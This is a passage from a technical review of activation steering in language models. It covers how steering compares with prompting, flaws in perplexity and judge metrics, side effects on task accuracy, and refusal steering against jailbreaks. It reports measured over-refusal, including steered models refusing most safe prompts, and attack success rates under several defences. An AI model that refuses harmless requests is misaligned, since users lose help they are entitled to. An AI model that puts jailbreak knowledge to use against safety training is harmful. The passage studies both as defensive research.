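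Steering and prompting can also work together. In another experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte tried to make four instruction-tuned models obey formatting rules, such as a required number of sections. Compliance was 62–86% with prompting alone. Adding a single-layer version of their method raised it to 83–93%, but coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points.

### Removing toxicity

The ranking reversed when Macocco and colleagues tried to remove toxicity. They gave the models prompts designed to elicit toxic text and measured how harmless the continuations were. All three steering methods beat both prompting and fine-tuning, and steering had at least a mild effect even on instruction-tuned models.

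To test prompting, Macocco and colleagues added a request to be kind or to avoid harmful language before the toxic prompt, so the input pushed the model in two conflicting directions. Steering may have worked better because it changes the activations whatever the prompt contains. The ten detoxifying requests were simple, though, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts might do better. They also tried to remove only toxicity, so the result may not extend to other concepts.

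The side effects of this reduction in toxicity are less clear, because the judge model's safety training often kept it from scoring instruction following on these prompts. Text that has collapsed into repetition can also count as harmless, so developers need to measure usefulness as well before they can rely on steering's advantage at removing toxicity.

### Why perplexity can miss broken text

Researchers often cite low perplexity as evidence that steering preserved fluency. Macocco and colleagues tested this measure by computing its rank correlation with the judge's fluency scores, using 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank the averages in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation with fluency was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words in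 a text divided by its total number of words.

A short calculation shows how repetition lowers perplexity. Suppose an outside model gives the three words of "Carrots are carrot" probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.01, and each word is one token. The perplexity is

$$(0.001 \times 0.1 \times 0.01)^{-1/3} = 100$$

Suppose the text then repeats the phrase. The outside model's predictions depend on the earlier words, so it might give each repeated word a probability of 0.9. Perplexity drops to about 10.5 after the second occurrence and 2.4 after the sixth. An ordinary sentence whose words each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, so by the sixth occurrence the broken text gets the better score.

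Actual outputs show the same pattern. The perplexities below are from Macocco and colleagues, and the ratios come from counting the words in each output.

| Output | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot" six times | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A sentence about a young rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 |
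| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The question about the carrot's sound is grammatical but has a high perplexity, because "carrot" is unexpected there and a short text offers little context for predicting each word. The more literary sentences from fine-tuned models were also fluent but hard to predict.

Perplexity can therefore be too low for repetitive text and too high for original text. These errors can cancel out in a ranking, which also helps to explain the correlation of exactly zero. Within one method, a sudden jump in perplexity as the steering strength rises may still be a sign of collapse.

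Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that if a transformer of a common type can confidently copy one sufficiently long string of zeros and ones, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with almost as low a perplexity. This happens because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a model gives each of the first 999 correct digits a probability of 0.999 and the last only 0.01. The copy will almost certainly be wrong, but the perplexity is 1.006, close to the minimum of 1. Similarly, a steered answer can contain one error that ruins it but hardly affects its perplexity.

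Given these findings, a nearly unchanged perplexity is weak evidence that a method preserved fluency. In Plug and Play's sentiment experiment, for example, human fluency ratings fell by three quarters of a point while perplexity stayed at about 42. Small perplexity differences between methods, such as those reported for PID steering and In-Distribution Steering, are also weak evidence of which method is more fluent. Higher perplexity doesn't prove damage either, because the text may only have become more original.

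Some studies, including those by Taimeskhanov and colleagues and by Aparin and Gaintseva, instead measure how well the steered model predicts a fixed text written by people. The model can't improve this score by repeating itself, because it doesn't write the text. The score shows how much steering disturbs prediction, but not whether the model's own sentences are readable.

The type-token ratio also has flaws. A random list of different words has a perfect ratio of 1, and long texts have lower ratios than short ones because common words recur. The ratio worked well in this experiment because the main fault in steered text was repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough to detect subtler damage from future methods.

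### Concept scores can reward broken text too

Concept presence can be measured with little compute by using a separate model to represent a text and the concept's name as vectors, then comparing the two. Macocco and colleagues found that this measure ranked methods almost exactly as the judge did, with a correlation of 0.97. But the repeated "Carrots are carrot" scored 0.60, higher than the 0.54 for the two sensible sentences about carrots. The similarity between a method's outputs also predicted its concept score very well, partly because outputs that only repeat the concept all look alike.

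*Steerable by Design* (2026) reports an extreme case on Pythia-2.8B, a small research model that had been fine-tuned on instructions. Doubling the strength of a difference-of-means vector raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 out of 2, but the quality score, which is the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction following, fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times that doubled strength, the quality score was 0.04 and the concept score was still rising, because the judge was finding the concept in incoherent text. In the same paper, a model with controls built in during pretraining raised its concept score from 0.37 to 1.31, while its quality score fell only from 1.30 to 1.19, so not every form of control has a steep trade-off.

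Judges also have difficulty scoring instruction following. Macocco and colleagues' judge gave 72% of outputs the top score. In 176 of the outputs that people also rated, the judge rated the link to the instruction as strong and the person rated it as weak. For instance, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", a model might define the word "belief" without explaining any particular belief, which human raters marked down but the judge did not. Average instruction-following scores may therefore make all methods look better than they are.

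### Steering and prompting on AxBench

For AxBench, Wu and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models on ten instructions per concept, at 14 strengths. The benchmark's score, out of 2, is the harmonic mean of concept presence, fluency and instruction following. Across two models and two layers in each, prompting averaged 0.894, ReFT-r1 0.543 and a difference of means 0.239.

Later methods narrowed the gap. The following scores are for steering at layer 20, and those for RePS and A-PSR come from Heyman and Vandeputte. RePS is the preference-based training objective from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025).

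| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Sparse autoencoder features scored low partly because Wu and colleagues chose them using existing automatic labels, which often describe individual words rather than ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features using labelled examples and came close to the benchmark's score for low-rank adaptation.

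Scores also depend on the experimental set-up. In the SPLIT experiments, which used only ten AxBench concepts, a difference of means scored 1.06 on Gemma-2-9B, more than three times its score in this table. It is safest to compare two methods' scores when the same researchers tested both.

For every method in the AxBench study, stronger steering lowered the instruction-following score. The harmonic mean combines the gain and the loss into one number, which can hide the size of each. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports them separately. Its table for Gemma-2-2B, shortened here, gives the change from the unsteered model on scales of 0 to 2, with each method at the strength that gave it the best harmonic mean.

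| Method | Concept gain | Instruction-following loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, and its text was almost as fluent, but it lost more than four times as much instruction following, so its text drifted further from the question. The difference-of-means method lost nearly as much on each quality measure as it gained in control.

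Steering often reduced fluency and instruction following more when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. With the difference of means, the concept gain stayed at 0.31, but the fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58 and the instruction-following loss from 0.27 to 0.61. A strength tuned in English may therefore seem to work in another language while reducing fluency and instruction following about twice as much.

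Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects, including losses on knowledge tests, into one score. On both models they tested, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. The average weights all eleven equally, so a developer who cares mainly about fluency might rank the methods differently. Unlike a single prompt, steering does have a strength that the developer can turn up when the prompt's effect is too weak.

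### Fifty behaviours and a much larger gap

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reported much greater damage. They tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, formatting habits and imitations of public figures. They added a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

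As the coefficient increased, the trait became stronger and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. The averages cover all trials, and Bas and Novak set no minimum coherence, so the low figure probably includes many answers at strengths that no developer would use. For example, if half the answers scored 88 for coherence and the other half scored 10, the average would be 49.

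When a study chooses the steering strength under a coherence limit, the limit rules out a gap this large. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty test, for example, fixed addition lowered coherence by only about six points. The trade-off then appears as weaker control. In Heyman and Vandeputte's results for Llama 3.1 8B, difference-of-means steering reached a trait score of only 30.2 when it had to match prompting's coherence, compared with 95.7 for prompting. A gap of about 40 points in coherence can therefore reflect a trade-off about as poor as a gap of 65 points in control.

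The drawbacks of steering also depended on the behaviour. Steering slightly outperformed prompting on personality traits (trait scores of 90.8 versus 87.9) and misaligned behaviour (71.3 versus 69.4), but did far worse on public figures (51.4 versus 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a model's disposition but can't supply facts about, say, Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and one layer, and another layer might suit public figures better. In their analysis of coefficients, personality traits also had lower peaks than stock characters such as pirates, the reverse of the order in their main results, so the ranking of categories is uncertain.

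The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered (correlation −0.045), so a developer can't use it to avoid searching for the right strength. Vectors built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed, probably because averaging had removed more of the noise.

### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison at one steering strength can favour almost any method. Suppose prompting has a concept score of 1.1 and a fluency score of 1.9, while steering scores 0.8 and 1.8 at a low strength and 1.4 and 1.0 at a higher one. Steering appears 0.1 points less fluent than prompting at the low strength and 0.9 points less fluent at the high one, but the two methods' concept scores differ in both cases. Linear interpolation between the two strengths gives steering a fluency score of 1.4 at a concept score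 of 1.1, which is 0.5 points below prompting at the same concept score.

Such a calculation needs a curve over many strengths, preferably one for each concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts outputs by whether the steering was too weak, successful or too strong, and finds that the range of successful strengths varies widely between concepts, prompts, methods and models. Using one strength for every concept would leave some unexpressed and make the output for others incoherent. The paper also excludes cases in which the unsteered output already shows the concept, such as an academic tone in a summary of an academic paper. Counting these cases as successes would overstate the effect of steering.

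Setting a minimum quality level is a practical alternative to reporting a full curve, but the result depends on the level chosen. *Persona Dosing* (2026) reports the highest trait score reached with average coherence of at least 75, and also gives results for lower limits. A method can meet a limit on the average even if some of its answers fail completely. For example, four answers that score 95 and one that scores 0 have a mean of 76. A strict limit can also remove the hardest cases from the comparison. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Linear-AcT did not meet a limit of 90 at any strength for one of five personality traits on Gemma, so the method's average covered only the other four.

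The steering strength should be chosen on different prompts from those used for the final scores, as in AxBench, because using the same outputs for both favors strengths that scored well by chance. The prompting baseline needs similar care. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) applies the same judge to both methods and compares steering with the average of the five prompts used to derive its vector. Coherence under prompting was usually above 90, but it fell to about 32 for one prompt when the model produced repetitive fragments. Searching over vectors let steering match or beat the prompt average for some concepts, but steering remained well behind for others even after a long search.

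Researchers can also check whether a ranking depends on the scoring format. Herbster and colleagues had their judge choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately, and the order of steering strengths hardly changed. Because the same judge model made both kinds of decision, this check can't reveal a bias that affects both, but blind human ratings of a sample can.

Finally, most of these tests are short. Macocco and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens and Wu and colleagues at 128, while a chatbot's answer often runs to several hundred. When Macocco and colleagues checked continuations of 300 tokens, their measures changed very little. But they used single prompts, and in Herbster and colleagues' tests, repetition under fixed addition grew over several turns of a conversation. Prompting also needs testing over several turns, because each turn puts the instruction further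 back in the text.

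## Effects on task-relevant features and abilities

Steered text can be fluent and on topic but still contain a wrong answer or an invented fact. A steering vector built to change one property usually changes others too, including some the model may need for its task.

### Why one vector changes several properties

The simplest reason is that directions overlap. Steering adds $\alpha s$ to an activation $h$, so the activation's projection onto any other direction $d$ of length one changes by

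$$d\cdot(h+\alpha s) - d\cdot h = \alpha\,(d\cdot s)$$

Suppose $s = (1, 0)$ represents cheerfulness and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ represents informality. Their dot product is 0.6, so steering along $s$ at a strength of 5 moves the activation 5 units towards cheerfulness and 3 units towards informality. A developer who knows about the overlap can remove it by steering along $s - 0.6\,d = (0.64, -0.48)$ instead. This vector is perpendicular to $d$, so it leaves informality unchanged, but at a strength of 5 it moves the activation only 3.2 units towards cheerfulness.

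Many researchers believe that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If so, some overlap between concepts is unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three directions in two dimensions, which cannot all be perpendicular, so steering along one must affect another.

Perpendicular directions can also interact, because later layers process them together. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that intervening on one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the model represented the other, and that this happened both ways. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for small interventions. If $u_j$ is the value of a feature in a later layer, steering changes it by

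$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla u_j(h)\cdot s$$

If the gradient $\nabla u_j(h)$ is (0.3, 1), steering along (1, 0) at a strength of 5 raises the feature by 1.5, even if the concept's own direction at the steered layer is (0, 1). Because the gradient depends on $h$, the same vector can have different side effects on different prompts.

The effect of steering on a task also depends on which tokens are steered. A vector added at every token also changes the activations at tokens the task depends on, such as the numbers in a sum or the names in an article. Adding the vector at a digit may change the answer, even if the same shift is harmless at a greeting.

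### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how common side effects are in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they could steer reliably, they found the range of steering strengths that did not make the text degenerate. They then generated answers at five strengths within that range, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours.

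Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, so the side effects depend on the vector's direction and are not a general response to disturbance.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern. Steering that made the model explain more also made it show more initiative and give less concise answers, while steering that made it explain less had the opposite effects. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so longer text alone does not explain the pattern.

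Side effects often depended on which of two features was being steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity between steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't capture these differences. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A developer therefore can't rule out a side effect by checking that two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

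Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), steering one concept through its feature had the intended effect but also significantly shifted unrelated concepts.

*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering for safety-related properties, found the largest side effects on social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgement. These side effects exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5% on other models, while effects on reasoning stayed below 2%.

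### Steered summaries

Summarisation is a useful test because the summary can be checked for accuracy against the source text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. They used difference-of-means vectors on 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at strengths from −5 to 5.

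They could control topic, sentiment and readability. Toxicity rose only at strengths of about 2 or more, where the text had usually collapsed into repeated insults. In one check, a judge model scored 250 summaries from 0 to 1 at each strength of readability steering, where positive strengths mean simpler language:

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
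| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 2 made the language no simpler, but it cut fluency by more than half and faithfulness by about a quarter.

The model may invent facts that suit the steering before its text becomes repetitive. One article was about criticism of the airline Finnair over flights in Ukrainian airspace. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the smallest Llama model wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers. Braun and colleagues counted contradictions of the source in 25 of this model's summaries per setting and found 4 without steering, 10 with negative sentiment steering and 9 with positive. Readability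 steering, which changes style more than content, produced 7 and 5. On Llama 8B, sentiment steering raised the count from 1 to 3 or 4. The samples are too small to settle any single comparison, but the count rose in every sentiment setting. Fluency scores would not reveal these errors.

Side effects between the four properties were rare. Steering Qwen 32B towards toxicity made sentiment more negative, but steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity. Other properties stayed stable until the text broke down, usually at strengths above 2. These effects look milder than those Ong and colleagues found, but four broad properties are less likely to overlap than 67 behaviours, many of them closely related. The task of summarising a given text also limits how much answers can vary.

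Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. On the smallest Llama model, a prompt for positive sentiment raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale of −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. On larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the best balance between control and damage at moderate strengths. On Gemma 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. Some of that gain is due to the prompt. The combination also amplified the damage at high strengths, so its advantage is that it needs less steering. Leaving tokens unsteered when their activations were already past the average positive example also reduced the damage, but it weakened control.

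### Exam answers under Auto Steer

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to sparse autoencoder features. It generates texts with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish the two groups and optimises the values of those features. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and a judge model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and, separately, for the requested behaviour.

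| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
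| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Accuracy was lower with Auto Steer than with prompting, at 46% versus 66% on the smaller model and 73% versus 87% on the larger one. Compared with the models given no request, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 and 12 points, respectively.

Accuracy varied widely around the averages, depending on the style requested. On Llama 8B, steering towards a concise or persuasive style left accuracy at about 61%. Accuracy was 33% for an emotional style, 32% for humour and 25% for an educational style, the same as random guessing on questions with four options. When the request was also added to the prompt, accuracy for the educational style recovered to 51%.

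Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it contained no answer in the required format, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lost the relevant knowledge. Responses without a properly formatted answer were often incoherent. Across responses, coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3. Hard questions could produce both poor reasoning and wrong answers, so this correlation is weak evidence that steering damaged the reasoning itself.

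Sprejer and colleagues attribute the losses to the steering mechanism, because the same requests caused no losses when given as prompts. But prompting changed behaviour much less, by 0.20 points on Llama 8B compared with 0.56 for Auto Steer. The test used only Goodfire's recommended strength, so it doesn't show how accurate the models would have been if Auto Steer had changed behaviour as little as prompting did. A lower strength might have avoided much of the loss, particularly on the 8B model. The very small effects on reasoning in *SteeringSafety* also suggest that losses this large are not typical of all steering.

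### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every vector at every strength takes a lot of computation, so it would help to identify troublesome ones in advance. Duan tried this on 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of a short text, then measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the logits shift in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

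The predictions use four kinds of information, all available without steering:

- how closely the feature's direction is crowded by the directions of other features, along with the lengths of its vectors
- how often and how evenly the feature is active
- which other features tend to be active with it
- how broadly its direction would change the logits if it acted on them directly

A linear model combined these measurements. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the measured values for features left out of the fit. The second column uses the plain count of later features that changed.

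| Model | Stability | Number of later features changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These correlations are moderate, but clearly stronger than those obtained from a feature's frequency or typical activation alone. The best single predictor of collateral changes was crowding in GPT-2 small and the direct effect on the logits in Pythia and Llama.

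Duan then used the predictions to choose features and steered with them on new texts. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy, but they were not significantly more stable. In Pythia, they were more stable but showed no clear reduction in collateral spread. GPT-2 small was the only model where they did better on both measures. Each group had 25 to 32 features. The benefit in Llama was less reliable when Duan repeated the experiment with a larger autoencoder. Duan also didn't check whether steering with the chosen features preserved accuracy on any task, so the predictions can help decide which features to test first, but those features still need testing.

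Ong and colleagues predicted changes in behaviour more directly. They used unsteered text to estimate how a change at the steered layer would appear four or five layers later, and trained a linear classifier to recognise each behaviour at that later layer. This method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases flagged as major side effects. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, since some behaviours shift easily whatever the developer steers.

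### Refusal steering applied to every input

Some losses occur because steering affects inputs that needed no correction. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *PatchBench*, using steering that makes a model refuse more requests. They collected harmful requests that each model had answered, then generated harmless requests with similar wording or structure. Good steering should make the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones.

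Two of the four methods compared use the same refusal vector at the same strength. Activation Steering adds it on every input, while Conditional Activation Steering adds it only if an activation resembles those from harmful requests. The table shows the model's MMLU accuracy and the percentage of harmless neighbours it did not refuse.

| Model | Neighbours: unsteered | Conditional | Every input | MMLU: unsteered | Conditional | Every input |
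|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 91.4 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 70.8 | 47.8 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8 | 76.8 | 28.4 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 41.2 |

Steering every input lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for conditional steering. Most of the loss on exam questions therefore came from steering inputs unrelated to harmful requests. The comparison is not quite exact, because conditional steering acts only on layers above the one where it checks the input, so it may steer fewer layers. Conditional steering also led the models to refuse fewer harmful requests than steering every input did.

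Conditional steering avoided only about three fifths of the loss on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, presumably because these requests often triggered it. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.07 points but reduced the share of these requests that the model answered by 26 points. General benchmarks can therefore miss severe damage close to the behaviour a developer wants to change.

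With AlphaSteer, which learns to apply almost no steering to harmless examples, Mistral-7B still answered 95.8% of the neighbours, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 10 points.

The methods ranked differently on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. It still answered 94.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones when every input was steered, about the same as with conditional steering, but only 74.8% with AlphaSteer. Steering every input also made this model refuse far fewer harmful requests than it made the other models refuse, so the steering's effective strength was probably lower here.

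### Direction, strength and unnecessary steering

A developer can also limit the damage by deciding in advance how much ability the model may lose. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect without lowering the score on any of three exams by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed the settings and repeated the tests on new questions.

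The effects on behaviour carried over almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but settings often failed the limits on lost ability when retested. Only 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit passed both tests again, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit and 76.8% under the 5-point limit. Statistical noise explains some of these failures, because a setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval was within the limit. If steering changed 5% of 1,500 answers, half for better and half for worse, the interval would reach about 1.1 points below zero, and the setting would fail the 1-point limit with no real loss of ability. Settings that met the limits could also lower abilities outside the three exams.

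Raj found that contrastive vectors changed behaviour much more than random vectors of the same length. This result and the near-zero effect of random directions on the 67 behaviours suggest that direction determines which other behaviours change. Aparin and Gaintseva found that even random rotations raised perplexity when they were large enough, so general damage to text depends less on direction.

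Repetition and invented facts in summaries come mainly from high steering strength, since Braun and colleagues found little of either when they applied the same vectors at low strength. Greater strength also magnifies the side effects of the steering direction, and Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew as control increased. Refusal steering lowered performance on exam questions mostly because it was applied to inputs that did not need it.

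The accuracy lost under Auto Steer can't be attributed to a particular cause in this way. The experiment used one steering strength, applied steering on every question and included no random features for comparison, so any of the three causes could account for much of the 20-point drop on Llama 8B.

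## How far steering lowers attack success

A jailbreak is a prompt that rewords a harmful request a chat model would refuse, in an attempt to get past the model's safety training. Steering can also weaken safety training, but it can make a model refuse more jailbreaks if the vector is chosen for that purpose. This is usually a refusal vector, computed as a difference of means.

In PatchBench, adding such a vector to every input caused false refusals and worsened answers to exam questions. False refusals add up because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, and steering cuts their success rate from 50% to 10% but raises false refusals by five percentage points. Steering then prevents 40 successful attacks but refuses about 5,000 more harmless requests. Most later methods try to reduce both side effects while still refusing as many attacks.

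### Amplifying one refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened refusal in Phi-3-mini by clamping a single sparse autoencoder feature. To find it, they had the model refuse one plainly harmful request and listed the fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They tried candidates on 250 test questions and kept the one that raised refusals of unsafe prompts most consistently.

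The table compares two clamping values against a system prompt with an instruction to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages. The multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation.

| Measure | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
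| Success of multi-turn attacks | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| School maths accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

At the higher value, the model refused nearly all unsafe prompts but also two thirds of the safe ones. It never refused an exam question, so the drop in exam scores came from worse answers.

The system prompt stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks on average than the feature at 12, and it hardly affected exam scores. But on one of the five topics, attacks succeeded 97% of the time with the system prompt and 45% with the feature at 12. The feature may have done better there partly because the request used to find it was on the same topic. On the other four topics, attacks succeeded on average 48% of the time without steering, 29% with the feature at 12 and 13% with the system prompt.

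### Training the model to tolerate the vector

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, reduced the cost by preparing the model before they steered it. A model has never met steered activations in training, and their method, KL-then-steer, gives it practice with them:

1. The software builds a steering vector for a randomly chosen concept, such as crime or anger, and gives it a random strength.
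2. It adds the vector while the model processes an ordinary, harmless request.
3. Training adjusts a low-rank adapter so that the model's next-token probabilities stay close to those of the original, unsteered model.
4. After training on 200,000 such requests, the developer steers the model with a vector for harmlessness.

With $p_v$ for the steered model in training, $p$ for the original and $V$ for the collection of vectors, the loss is

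$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_v(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The vector still affected jailbreaks after this training, even though the training might be expected to make the model immune to steering. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to how little the jailbreaks resemble the training requests.

The tests on Llama-2-chat-7B covered two kinds of attack. The first used plain requests and fixed jailbreak prompts. The second assumed an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer. MT-Bench measures helpfulness in conversation, with scores out of 10.

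| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Attacks through the answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsteered | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original, steered | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| KL-then-steer | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Preference training, unsteered | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer with preference training | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

Preference training changes a model's weights so that it favours safe answers over unsafe ones. Stickland and colleagues report that combining it with KL-then-steer prevented 44% of jailbreaks and left the model almost as helpful as before. In their detailed results, however, the combination lowered attack success by only about a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%. KL-then-steer alone prevented about 13% of jailbreaks and preference training alone prevented 30%, so preference training accounts for most of the combined effect.

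The clearer benefit of KL-then-steer is that steering reduces the model's helpfulness less. At the same steering strength, the original model lost 0.48 points of helpfulness, while the model prepared with KL-then-steer lost 0.10. Stronger steering lowered the success of attacks through the answer to 74% on both models, but the original scored 4.67 for helpfulness and the prepared model 5.17.

Steering only the prompts that a separate safety classifier flagged also avoided the loss of helpfulness. This setup kept the original model's full helpfulness score of 6.53, but 20.0% of jailbreaks still succeeded. The classifier flagged about 70% of the prompts in the attack set, so the rest received no steering.

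### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer needs neither a classifier nor any change to the model's weights. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a new vector from each activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\Delta h$$

The matrix should turn a harmless activation into zero and a harmful one into the refusal vector $r$. If the columns of $H_b$ are activations from harmless prompts and those of $H_m$ are activations from harmful ones, the two conditions are

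$$\Delta H_b = 0, \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R$$

where every column of $R$ is $r$. The first condition means that each row of $\Delta$ lies in the null space of $H_b$, the set of directions perpendicular to every harmless activation. To enforce it, the method writes $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$. The matrix $P$ removes the part of an activation that lies along the harmless examples and keeps the rest. The method computes it from $H_bH_b^\top$:

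$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top$$

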